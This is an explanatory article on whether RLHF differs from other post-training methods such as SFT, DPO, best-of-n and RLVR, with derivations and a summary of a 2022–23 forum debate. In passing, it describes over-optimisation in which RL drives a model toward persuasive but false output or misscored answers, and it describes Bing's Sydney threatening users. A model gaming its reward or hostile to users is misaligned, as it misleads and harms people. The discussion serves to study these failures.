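# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback special among post-training methods?

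## How a language model is tuned after pretraining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes the language model more likely to write answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 on simple simulated robots and Atari games. It became the standard method for training chat assistants after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

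RLHF is one form of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. Developers now have half a dozen other forms, and most models go through several. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF does anything the others cannot. Much of the disagreement is about what data each method needs and what it changes in the model.

### What pretraining produces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, until it predicts existing text well. That text is often 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents, according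 to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

Pretraining does not reward a model for answering questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions from the same worksheet, and a base model reproduces this mixture. Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

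GPT-3 fails more obviously when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It might well respond with more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang, as Fortune (2022) reported. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 does this because it tries to guess the pattern "if this was text on a random webpage."

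GPT-3 could often do such tasks when given a carefully written prompt with a few examples, so OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the tuning as a way to "unlock" what the model could already do. It reported that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Many developers have since added a phase of mid-training, which is continued next-token training on selected data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this phase, so their base model had seen both before it was tuned.

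### One prompt through the RLHF pipeline

The InstructGPT pipeline has three steps, and the moon-landing request can go through all of them.

In the first step, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of the desired answers to some 13,000 prompts. For the moon landing prompt, a demonstration would be a few plain sentences about people who flew there in a rocket. The contractors also had to write most of the prompts, because users of the raw GPT-3 seldom sent it instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations. After this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model already answers a prompt instead of continuing its text.

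Next, the SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranks them. Lambert illustrates the choice with two replies to the moon-landing request. One begins with the Apollo program and a successful lunar landing in 1969, and the other tells of a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Most people would pick the second for a six-year-old. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The judgments were noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

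These pairs train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made. Because the formula uses only the gap, a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Their reward model picked the preferred answer 72% of the time for contractors whose rankings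 it was trained on and 70% for other contractors, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

The third step needs no new human labels. The model receives one of 31,000 prompts and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the parameters so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely. The goal of this step is to find the model π that maximises

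E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average score of the answers y that π writes to prompts x from the dataset. On its own, it would push the model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly. The second term limits this by penalizing π for moving away from the reference model π₀, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved. It is the average, over the answers π writes, of the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under π minus the natural logarithm of its probability under π₀. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model therefore adds a penalty of about 2.3β. The number β determines how much the score must rise to offset a given change in the model.

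The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people want. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers with cheerful endings, training without the penalty could fill the moon-landing answer with so much cheer that it becomes useless despite a very high score. This is called over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary next-token training into the third step, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several public language benchmarks.

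After these steps, InstructGPT's reply to the moon-landing request began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw." Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers, and for commercial systems they usually do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process that developers rarely run in a single pass.

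### The other methods

Supervised fine-tuning can be the first step of post-training or all of it. It requires prompts paired with good answers, which people or other models can write. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of an example answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The model learns both the content and the style of the examples, but it gets no information about what makes an answer bad.

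Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons that would otherwise train a reward model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward model's score replaced by β times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. Each update widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, though both answers can become less likely as it widens, as Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't require generating answers during training, but it still follows mathematically from the KL-penalised objective above.

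In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the user sees the best one. This changes no parameters, but the model must generate n times as much text for every request. Developers can also generate the extra answers just once and fine-tune the model on the best ones. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a variant in which people commented on a first draft, the model wrote several revisions, and the revision that best incorporated the comments became a training example.

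In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge. It reads the competing answers, often together with a list of written principles, and picks the better one. Developers can then use its choices to train a reward model or to run DPO, just as they would use human choices. According to Lambert, much of the preference data in what is still called RLHF now comes from models. AI feedback is easier to scale than human feedback, but the trained model may inherit its judge's biases.

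Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces learned scores with a program that checks answers, so it needs problems with known solutions or tests. A maths answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and code is rewarded for passing tests. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero, and the system discards the group. RLVR has mostly been used for maths, code and instructions with countable constraints, because a program cannot check something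 like an explanation of the moon landing in this way.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the single token that came next. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) began its post-training this way. The student moves towards the teacher's whole way of writing, including anything the teacher learned from human feedback.

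### On-policy and offline training

These methods also differ in whose answers they train on. Suppose a model tends to open its explanation of the moon landing with the Apollo program's budget. An offline method trains on a fixed dataset, which might contain two explanations by other models and a label showing which one people preferred. If neither mentions the budget, training can affect the habit only indirectly. An on-policy method trains on explanations the model writes itself. When one opens with the budget and gets a low score, training makes that opening less likely. The updated model then writes the next explanation, so the training data change as the model's faults change.

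Ordinary SFT and DPO are offline, while RLHF and RLVR are on-policy or nearly so, since large systems often train on answers from a slightly older version of the model. But these pairings are only customary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model whose DPO stage used on-policy preference data. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation is on-policy because the student model generates the text and the teacher model supplies target probabilities at each point in it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, classifies methods mainly by this distinction rather than by their historical names.

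### How the methods combine

Few recent models are tuned with only one method. The best-documented example of combining methods is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, for which Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions. The base model has several tuned variants. One of them, Olmo 3 Think, reasons at length before it answers and is tuned in three stages.

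The first stage is SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers, so this stage is also distillation. For some kinds of prompt, the team kept only answers that a program verified as correct.

DPO follows, on 200,000 pairs of answers that nobody ranked. The preferred answer always came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. The improvement came from the contrast between the two answers, since more SFT on the preferred answers alone made Olmo worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sums up the usual division of labour as form from SFT, taste from preference tuning and judgment from verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 is an exception because its preference stage was meant to improve reasoning.

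The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the answers to mathematics problems, coding problems and instructions with explicit constraints, and a language model grades each general chat answer between 0 and 1. The team dropped the KL penalty and reported that training stayed stable without it and did not over-optimise.

None of the three stages used human comparisons, though the models that supplied the answers and grades had themselves been post-trained. The work was a substantial addition to pretraining, taking about 9 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter version, including repeated runs to find good settings. Lambert, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), writes that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main driver of frontier progress in 18 months.

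Other developers arrange the stages differently. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one experimental branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Limite 1B* alternated SFT with reinforcement learning because long stretches of reinforcement learning became unstable. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, RLHF is one part of a final stage that also rewards verified answers and completed tasks.

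## What it would mean for RLHF to be special

Researchers use the name RLHF for different procedures. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it both to training on an existing preference dataset and to training while developers keep collecting comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the KL penalty in its definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the feedback, label collection and reward model learning as the main components, and covers the reinforcement learning that follows in a separate section. A claim that RLHF is special could be about any of these parts, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

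### Three ingredients

RLHF combines three choices that developers could make separately: who judges the answers, what form the judgment takes, and whether the model trains on its own answers.

The judge can be a person, another model or a program. In RLHF, people judge indirectly, through a reward model that predicts the contractors' judgments while the language model trains.

The judgment can be a demonstration, a comparison or a score. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. RLHF variants also ask people to rank or score whole groups of answers, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes. Even a full ranking of nine answers carries about 18 bits, far less than the text of one written answer. Comparisons are useful because people can make them where no correct answer exists. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the example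 of choosing the better of two poems, and contrasts this with SFT and RLVR, which assume some notion of a correct answer.

Whose answers the model trains on determines which situations it gets practice in. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the prompt plus the text so far a state. Polished demonstrations rarely include the state that follows an arithmetic slip, whereas a model's own answers do. Nie sorts methods by where the states come from and where the signal comes from. Dividing the signal into its judge and its form gives this table:

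| Method | Who judges | Form of the signal | Does the model train on its own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers | Person | Demonstration | No |
| SFT on best-of-n winners | Reward model or program | Score, used only to select a demonstration | Yes, from the start of each round |
| DPO, usual form | Person or model | Comparison | No |
| DPO on fresh samples | Person or model | Comparison | Yes |
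| RLHF | Person, through a reward model | Comparisons converted into scores | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Model | Usually comparisons converted into scores | Yes |
| RLVR | Program | Score | Yes |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | Teacher model | Demonstration, sometimes with token probabilities | No |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher model | Token probabilities or short continuations | Yes |
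| Best-of-n sampling | Reward model or program | Score | No training |

Most everyday comparisons are between methods that differ in more than one column. RLHF and SFT on human-written answers both use a signal from people, but they differ in the form of the signal and the source of the answers. RLVR differs from RLHF in the judge and the form of the signal, and usually in the prompts. Only AI feedback differs from RLHF in a single column.

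### The swap test

A property belongs to RLHF only if it disappears when a researcher changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Suppose RLHF models flatter users more than SFT models do. If the flattery remains when another model replaces the human judges, human judgment is not the cause. If it disappears when the model stops training on its own answers, the cause is on-policy training, and other on-policy methods may well share the problem. RLHF as a whole would be special only if some property disappeared no matter which ingredient the researcher changed.

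Holding everything else fixed is hard, because that includes the base model, the prompts and the amount of training. Nie's own experiment illustrates the difficulty. Nie trained a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) on school-level maths problems, of which the base model solved 44.8%. A deliberately harsh SFT run lowered that to 42.0%, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%. Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher to continue answers that a student model had begun, and trained the student on the continuations. The student scored higher than its teacher on both tests, with 46.6% in maths and 43.0% on MMLU.

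Nie attributes this to the student's training on its own states. But a gentler SFT run reached 51.2% in maths with no loss on MMLU, compared with the 47.2% in maths that Nie got from on-policy reinforcement learning. So the harsh settings probably caused much of the damage. The form of the signal mattered too. When the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities instead of a continuation, maths accuracy fell to 4%, even though the student was still training on its own states.

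### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer runs DPO on fresh samples with human labels. The model writes two answers to each prompt, a person picks one, DPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats. All three ingredients are the same as in RLHF, and the updates are also similar. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of DPO is equivalent to GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, with two answers per prompt. With one winner and one loser, subtracting the group average leaves rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, so training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, as DPO does.

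The remaining difference is that this version of DPO has no separate reward model, so a person has to label every new pair, whereas InstructGPT's reward model could score any number of new answers without further human work. If RLHF does better, the reward model is a more plausible explanation than human feedback or on-policy training, since both methods have those.

SFT on best-of-n winners is a harder case. If a reward model trained on human comparisons picks the winners, the feedback comes from the same source as in RLHF, and the answers come from the current model, at least at the start of each round. But if the model samples 16 answers to a prompt, training ignores the 15 losers, so nothing pushes the model away from them.

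That push against dispreferred answers seems to matter. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports a toy experiment with a fixed dataset of mediocre answers, in which best-of-n training learned a better policy once the researchers added a term against the dispreferred answers. With full-size language models, DPO improved on the starting model much more than SFT on the preferred answers did. The Olmo 3 team saw the same contrast in its preference stage. The push disappears when the form of the signal changes, but it doesn't make RLHF special, because DPO has it too.

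### Four meanings of "interchangeable"

Even a careful test that swaps RLHF for another method can give different answers depending on what the researcher measures. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris compared RLHF with other ways of getting useful work from a pretrained model, such as writing a careful prompt or generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best. Whether RLHF is interchangeable with that last method, known as best-of-100, may depend on the measure used.

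Two methods are interchangeable in the sense of having the same theoretical optimum if unlimited data and perfect training would lead them to the same model. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Best-of-100 also starts from the reference model and favours high-scoring answers. In the comments under his post, Shlegeris claimed only that there is no general reason to expect worse distortions from reinforcement learning, not that the two resulting distributions are identical.

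RLHF would be special if other methods couldn't match its quality on the same budget. Best-of-100 generates a hundred answers for every request, while RLHF uses a lot of compute during training but adds almost none afterwards. The number of samples needed also grows very fast as the target score rises, so best-of-n eventually becomes impractical. Shlegeris thought RLHF was probably more powerful than prompting too, which would let a developer reach a given level of performance with a less capable model.

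**Same side effects.** Two models may have equal average quality and fail in different ways. The commenter LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one bad sentence to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences that score above 99 produces the bad one about once in 10,000 draws, and best-of-100 produces it about as often. Reinforcement learning strongly pushes the model to write it every time. If all the sentences were equally likely at the start, the formula above shows that keeping the bad sentence down to half of the output requires a β of about 7,200. At that setting the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the training has barely shifted the model toward better ordinary sentences.

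The example is extreme, and real rewards can be clipped. The commenter davidad argued more generally that web text preserves some connection between sounding well reasoned and being right. He said that selecting among outputs keeps this connection, while reinforcement learning breaks it by optimising what raters notice. Sam Marks built a toy model in which this happens. Its output mixes three components, one true and persuasive, one only true and one only persuasive, and raters can measure only persuasiveness. If the component that is only persuasive is also the most persuasive of the three, reinforcement learning shifts all the weight onto it and truthfulness drops to zero, while selecting persuasive outputs still favours truthful ones. Christiano replied that the two methods differ here because the toy model cannot represent the theoretical optimum. Marks also doubted that the example explained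 the over-optimisation seen in practice.

**Same reachable abilities.** If a model finds a correct proof once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-100 will include it in about one of every 1,000 requests. On-policy reinforcement learning also can't reward the proof until the model produces it, but SFT can train the model on a proof somebody else wrote. *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes this difference in terms of effective support, which is everything a model does with more than some small probability. The threshold is necessary because nearly any text has a probability above zero. According to the survey, SFT can bring new behaviour above the threshold, while on-policy reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among behaviours already above it, with possible exceptions when exploration is strong or the feedback covers intermediate steps.

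### The dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known argument about whether RLHF matters took place in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was partly about what the term meant. Shlegeris distinguished RLHF with unaided human judges from RLHF "broadly construed", which covers fine-tuning on any overseer's evaluations, including those of people assisted by AI. The broad definition makes reinforcement learning from AI feedback a kind of RLHF, so whether human judges are special no longer helps decide whether RLHF is. Davidad objected that the narrow version was obviously insufficient for making powerful AI safe and the broad version obviously useful, so agreeing on either settled very little.

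The main exchange began with Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which responded to the charge that RLHF research had hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable. Christiano wrote that RLHF was not that important commercially, since "imitation learning works nearly as well" and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, guessing that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Their disagreement depends on several separate premises.

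Habryka said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano pointed to a stronger underlying model, training for conversation, easier public access and a public that had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was. He also said he had seen real but modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which it tuned with RLHF. Christiano's argument is stronger, because RLHF was far from the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

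Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka doubted this and called it the likely crux of their disagreement. Neither could point to a version of ChatGPT trained that way.

Habryka argued that RLHF is more flexible because it can train a model for a wider range of tasks, and that writing suitable demonstrations would have been much more painful. He thought it would be especially hard to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things through demonstrations alone. Christiano replied that supervised data gives finer control over what a model does, though he agreed that "supervised fine-tuning is worse" for other reasons. Habryka's explanation is plausible, since it is often easier to recognise a bad answer than to write a good one. But DPO would have the same advantage, because it also learns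 from judgements of answers rather than demonstrations.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known by its internal name Sydney, which threatened and insulted some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had used the next best technique after RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself a lot and earlier models without RLHF did not. In any case, Sydney fails the swap test as evidence because it ran on an early version of GPT-4, read live search results and was released in a hurry, and accounts conflict on whether Microsoft used RLHF at all. The episode does suggest looking for a difference in how well models avoid bad answers. One participant in the discussion guessed that RLHF may help much more with this than with improving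 good answers, an effect that average benchmark scores would mostly miss.

*Whether learned rewards are an advance.* Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that rewards learned from people withstand more optimisation than earlier reward functions before they produce unintended results. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues offer some support. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, and its backflip was more elegant than the one produced by a reward function that took the researchers two hours to write. Habryka was unimpressed, since rewarding an agent whenever a person approves is among the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning. Ngo may well be right, but he was comparing learned rewards with hand-written ones. SFT has no reward to over-optimise, so his argument doesn't settle whether SFT could do the same job.

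Christiano later added a footnote saying that people overestimate the practical effect of RLHF relative to "the counterfactual training techniques". To show this, he would need two models tuned from the same base with the same amount of human labour, one on dialogues that people wrote or selected and the other with RLHF. Ordinary users would have to find them about equally good, and people trying to provoke bad behaviour would have to succeed about equally often. Habryka would need the RLHF model to stay clearly ahead after a serious, well-funded attempt at SFT. To credit RLHF in particular, he would also need it to beat DPO on the same comparisons. Testing Ngo's claim would require measuring true quality as optimisation increases, and comparing learned human rewards with a model judge or a checking program. Testing Shlegeris's comparison would require matching RLHF and best-of-n for usefulness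 and then counting the rare failures of each.

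## Why the methods are equivalent in theory

Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same model. RLHF's KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and reinforcement learning is only one way to reach it. SFT would also reach it with suitable demonstrations, and best-of-n sampling comes close. Any lasting difference between the methods must therefore come from a condition that real training does not meet.

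### The solution of the KL-penalised objective

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over every possible answer y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Since r equals β times the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the sum becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

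where π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z  and  Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has a single maximum, at π = π*. Lambert gives the full proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for an agent that takes many steps.

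Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the factors e^(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the factors, so C then has most of the probability.

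Giving answer C every time would earn the highest reward, 2, but at β = 1 the penalty would be 2.30, for a total score of −0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.50, and the optimum scores 0.77.

An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the amount of reward a rare answer needs matters more. Li and Liu (2026) show in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a rare answer overtakes a common one when the gap in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. C starts out six times less likely than A, and log 6 is about 1.8, so an advantage of two points is just enough at β = 1. At the same β, an answer a million times less likely than A would need an advantage of about 13.8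 points.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained their method by turning this formula around. Taking logarithms on both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Anyone who had the optimal model could compute the rewards from it, except for the term with Z(x), which is a sum over every text the model could write. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

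P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

The example confirms this. At β = 1, C is 3.43 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the logarithm of 3.43 is 1.23. A is 0.46 times as likely, which gives −0.77. The difference is 2, the same as the original gap in reward, and the formula predicts that people choose C over A 88% of the time.

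The last step is to put the model being trained, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, this is the DPO loss:

Loss = − average of log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) )

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. If people prefer C to A 88% of the time, then with unlimited comparisons the loss is lowest when the formula also gives 88%. Fitting all the pairs this way leads to the same probabilities as in the table. A smaller β again moves the model further from π₀, because the log ratios must be larger to give the same percentages.

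In principle, omitting a separate reward model loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. Every reward function that comparisons could distinguish therefore corresponds to a possible language model.

The table also shows that at β = 1, B stays slightly more likely than C, although people prefer C. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have the same objective only if the optimum always ranks the preferred answer higher. That condition looks too strong. B and C violate it, yet their log ratios still differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do, so the DPO formula holds. The finding is more useful as a warning that, with either method, even perfect training can leave a bad answer ahead when the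 reference model strongly favours it.

### SFT and best-of-n in the same terms

SFT has no reward, but Li and Liu define an implied reward for each answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the demonstrations to its probability under the reference model. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives the distribution of the demonstrations, which SFT would reproduce with perfect training. If people wrote answers A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the implied rewards at β = 1 would be −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the rewards in the table, each lowered by 0.77, so SFT and RLHF would end at the same model.

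This equivalence is weaker than the one between DPO and RLHF. Any set of demonstrations has an implied reward, and nothing ensures that this reward matches what people would prefer. The construction also fails when the reference model assigns a demonstration zero probability, because the implied reward is then infinite.

Developers could also run SFT on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting a reward model is already a way of imitating the preferred answers, so SFT and RLHF should share an optimum given full data coverage and unlimited computation. The derivation replaces a sum over all possible answers with a sum over the two answers in each pair, and this substitution matters in the example. If the reference model writes both answers in every pair and people choose between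 them as Bradley-Terry predicts, the preferred answers are A 47% of the time, B 37% and C 16%. One round of SFT would reproduce these proportions, giving C less than half the share it gets from RLHF at β = 1, however much data there was.

SFT and RLHF also measure distance from their targets in opposite directions. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which heavily penalises giving low probability to any demonstrated answer. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to π*, which penalises writing answers that are rare under π*. Both divergences are zero when the model matches its target exactly. When it cannot, SFT tends to spread probability over everything demonstrated, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it on some of the good answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute RLHF's better results in practice to this difference.

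With the same three answers, best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens 13% of the time. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which happens 34% of the time, and B the remaining 53%. The average reward is 1.21, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.52 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An RLHF optimum with the same divergence, at a β of about 0.75, has an average reward of 1.26. So best-of-4 is close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence.

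Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many samples it draws. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely, which is usually true of long texts. The paper also cites later proofs that the trade-off becomes optimal in the limit.

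Best-of-n still differs from RLHF because it uses only the order of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes none of its choices, but has the same effect on the RLHF optimum as halving β. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was, while RLHF has no such fixed limit.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π* as an actual posterior, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, the reward counts as evidence 7.39 times as strong for C as for A. Reinforcement learning is then a form of variational inference, because it searches for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the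 language model can represent.

On this view, a developer doing post-training first decides on a target distribution and then chooses a way to approximate it. One way is reinforcement learning. Another is to filter the output, for example by discarding unacceptable answers and sampling again. Either step can fail independently of the other, since even a perfect training algorithm will reproduce a bad target.

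The Bayesian view also explains why the KL penalty is important. Without it, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent. They also note that generative distributional control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that RLHF works because it stays close to a well-chosen distribution.

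This is a good argument against treating reinforcement learning as indispensable. It is less persuasive as an account of RLHF as a whole, because the reward still determines the target, and Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. They also acknowledge that their view doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments, and that it offers little help in choosing settings.

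### The equivalence theorems

The DPO derivation shows that the two methods agree when they fit the true preferences perfectly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that they agree even on a limited dataset, whatever its noise and gaps. The paper has three main results.

- Without a reference model, and with a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty, two-stage RLHF has the same solution as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons.
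- With a reference model, RLHF has the same solution as DPO.
- One version of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, makes on average exactly the same updates as SFT.

The first two results follow from a basic property of maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to data. Estimating the side of a square from noisy measurements and then squaring it gives the same answer as estimating the area directly. Similarly, a reward function and its optimal language model are two descriptions of the same object. RLHF finds the best-fitting reward function and then converts it into a language model, whereas DPO searches among those language models directly.

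Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, and sampling more answers from the language model produces no new human judgments. The SPIN result shows a related limit of on-policy training. The extra term for the model's own answers averages out to zero because all of them are treated as equally bad. A model therefore learns from its own answers only if something distinguishes the better ones from the worse.

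The proofs that RLHF matches direct fitting need three premises. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same set of reward functions, both training stages must find the exact optimum, and, for the DPO result, the language model must be able to represent the optimal model. Swamy and colleagues found in their own experiments that training on fresh samples still beat offline DPO, so at least one premise must fail in practice.

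### Matching reward and language models

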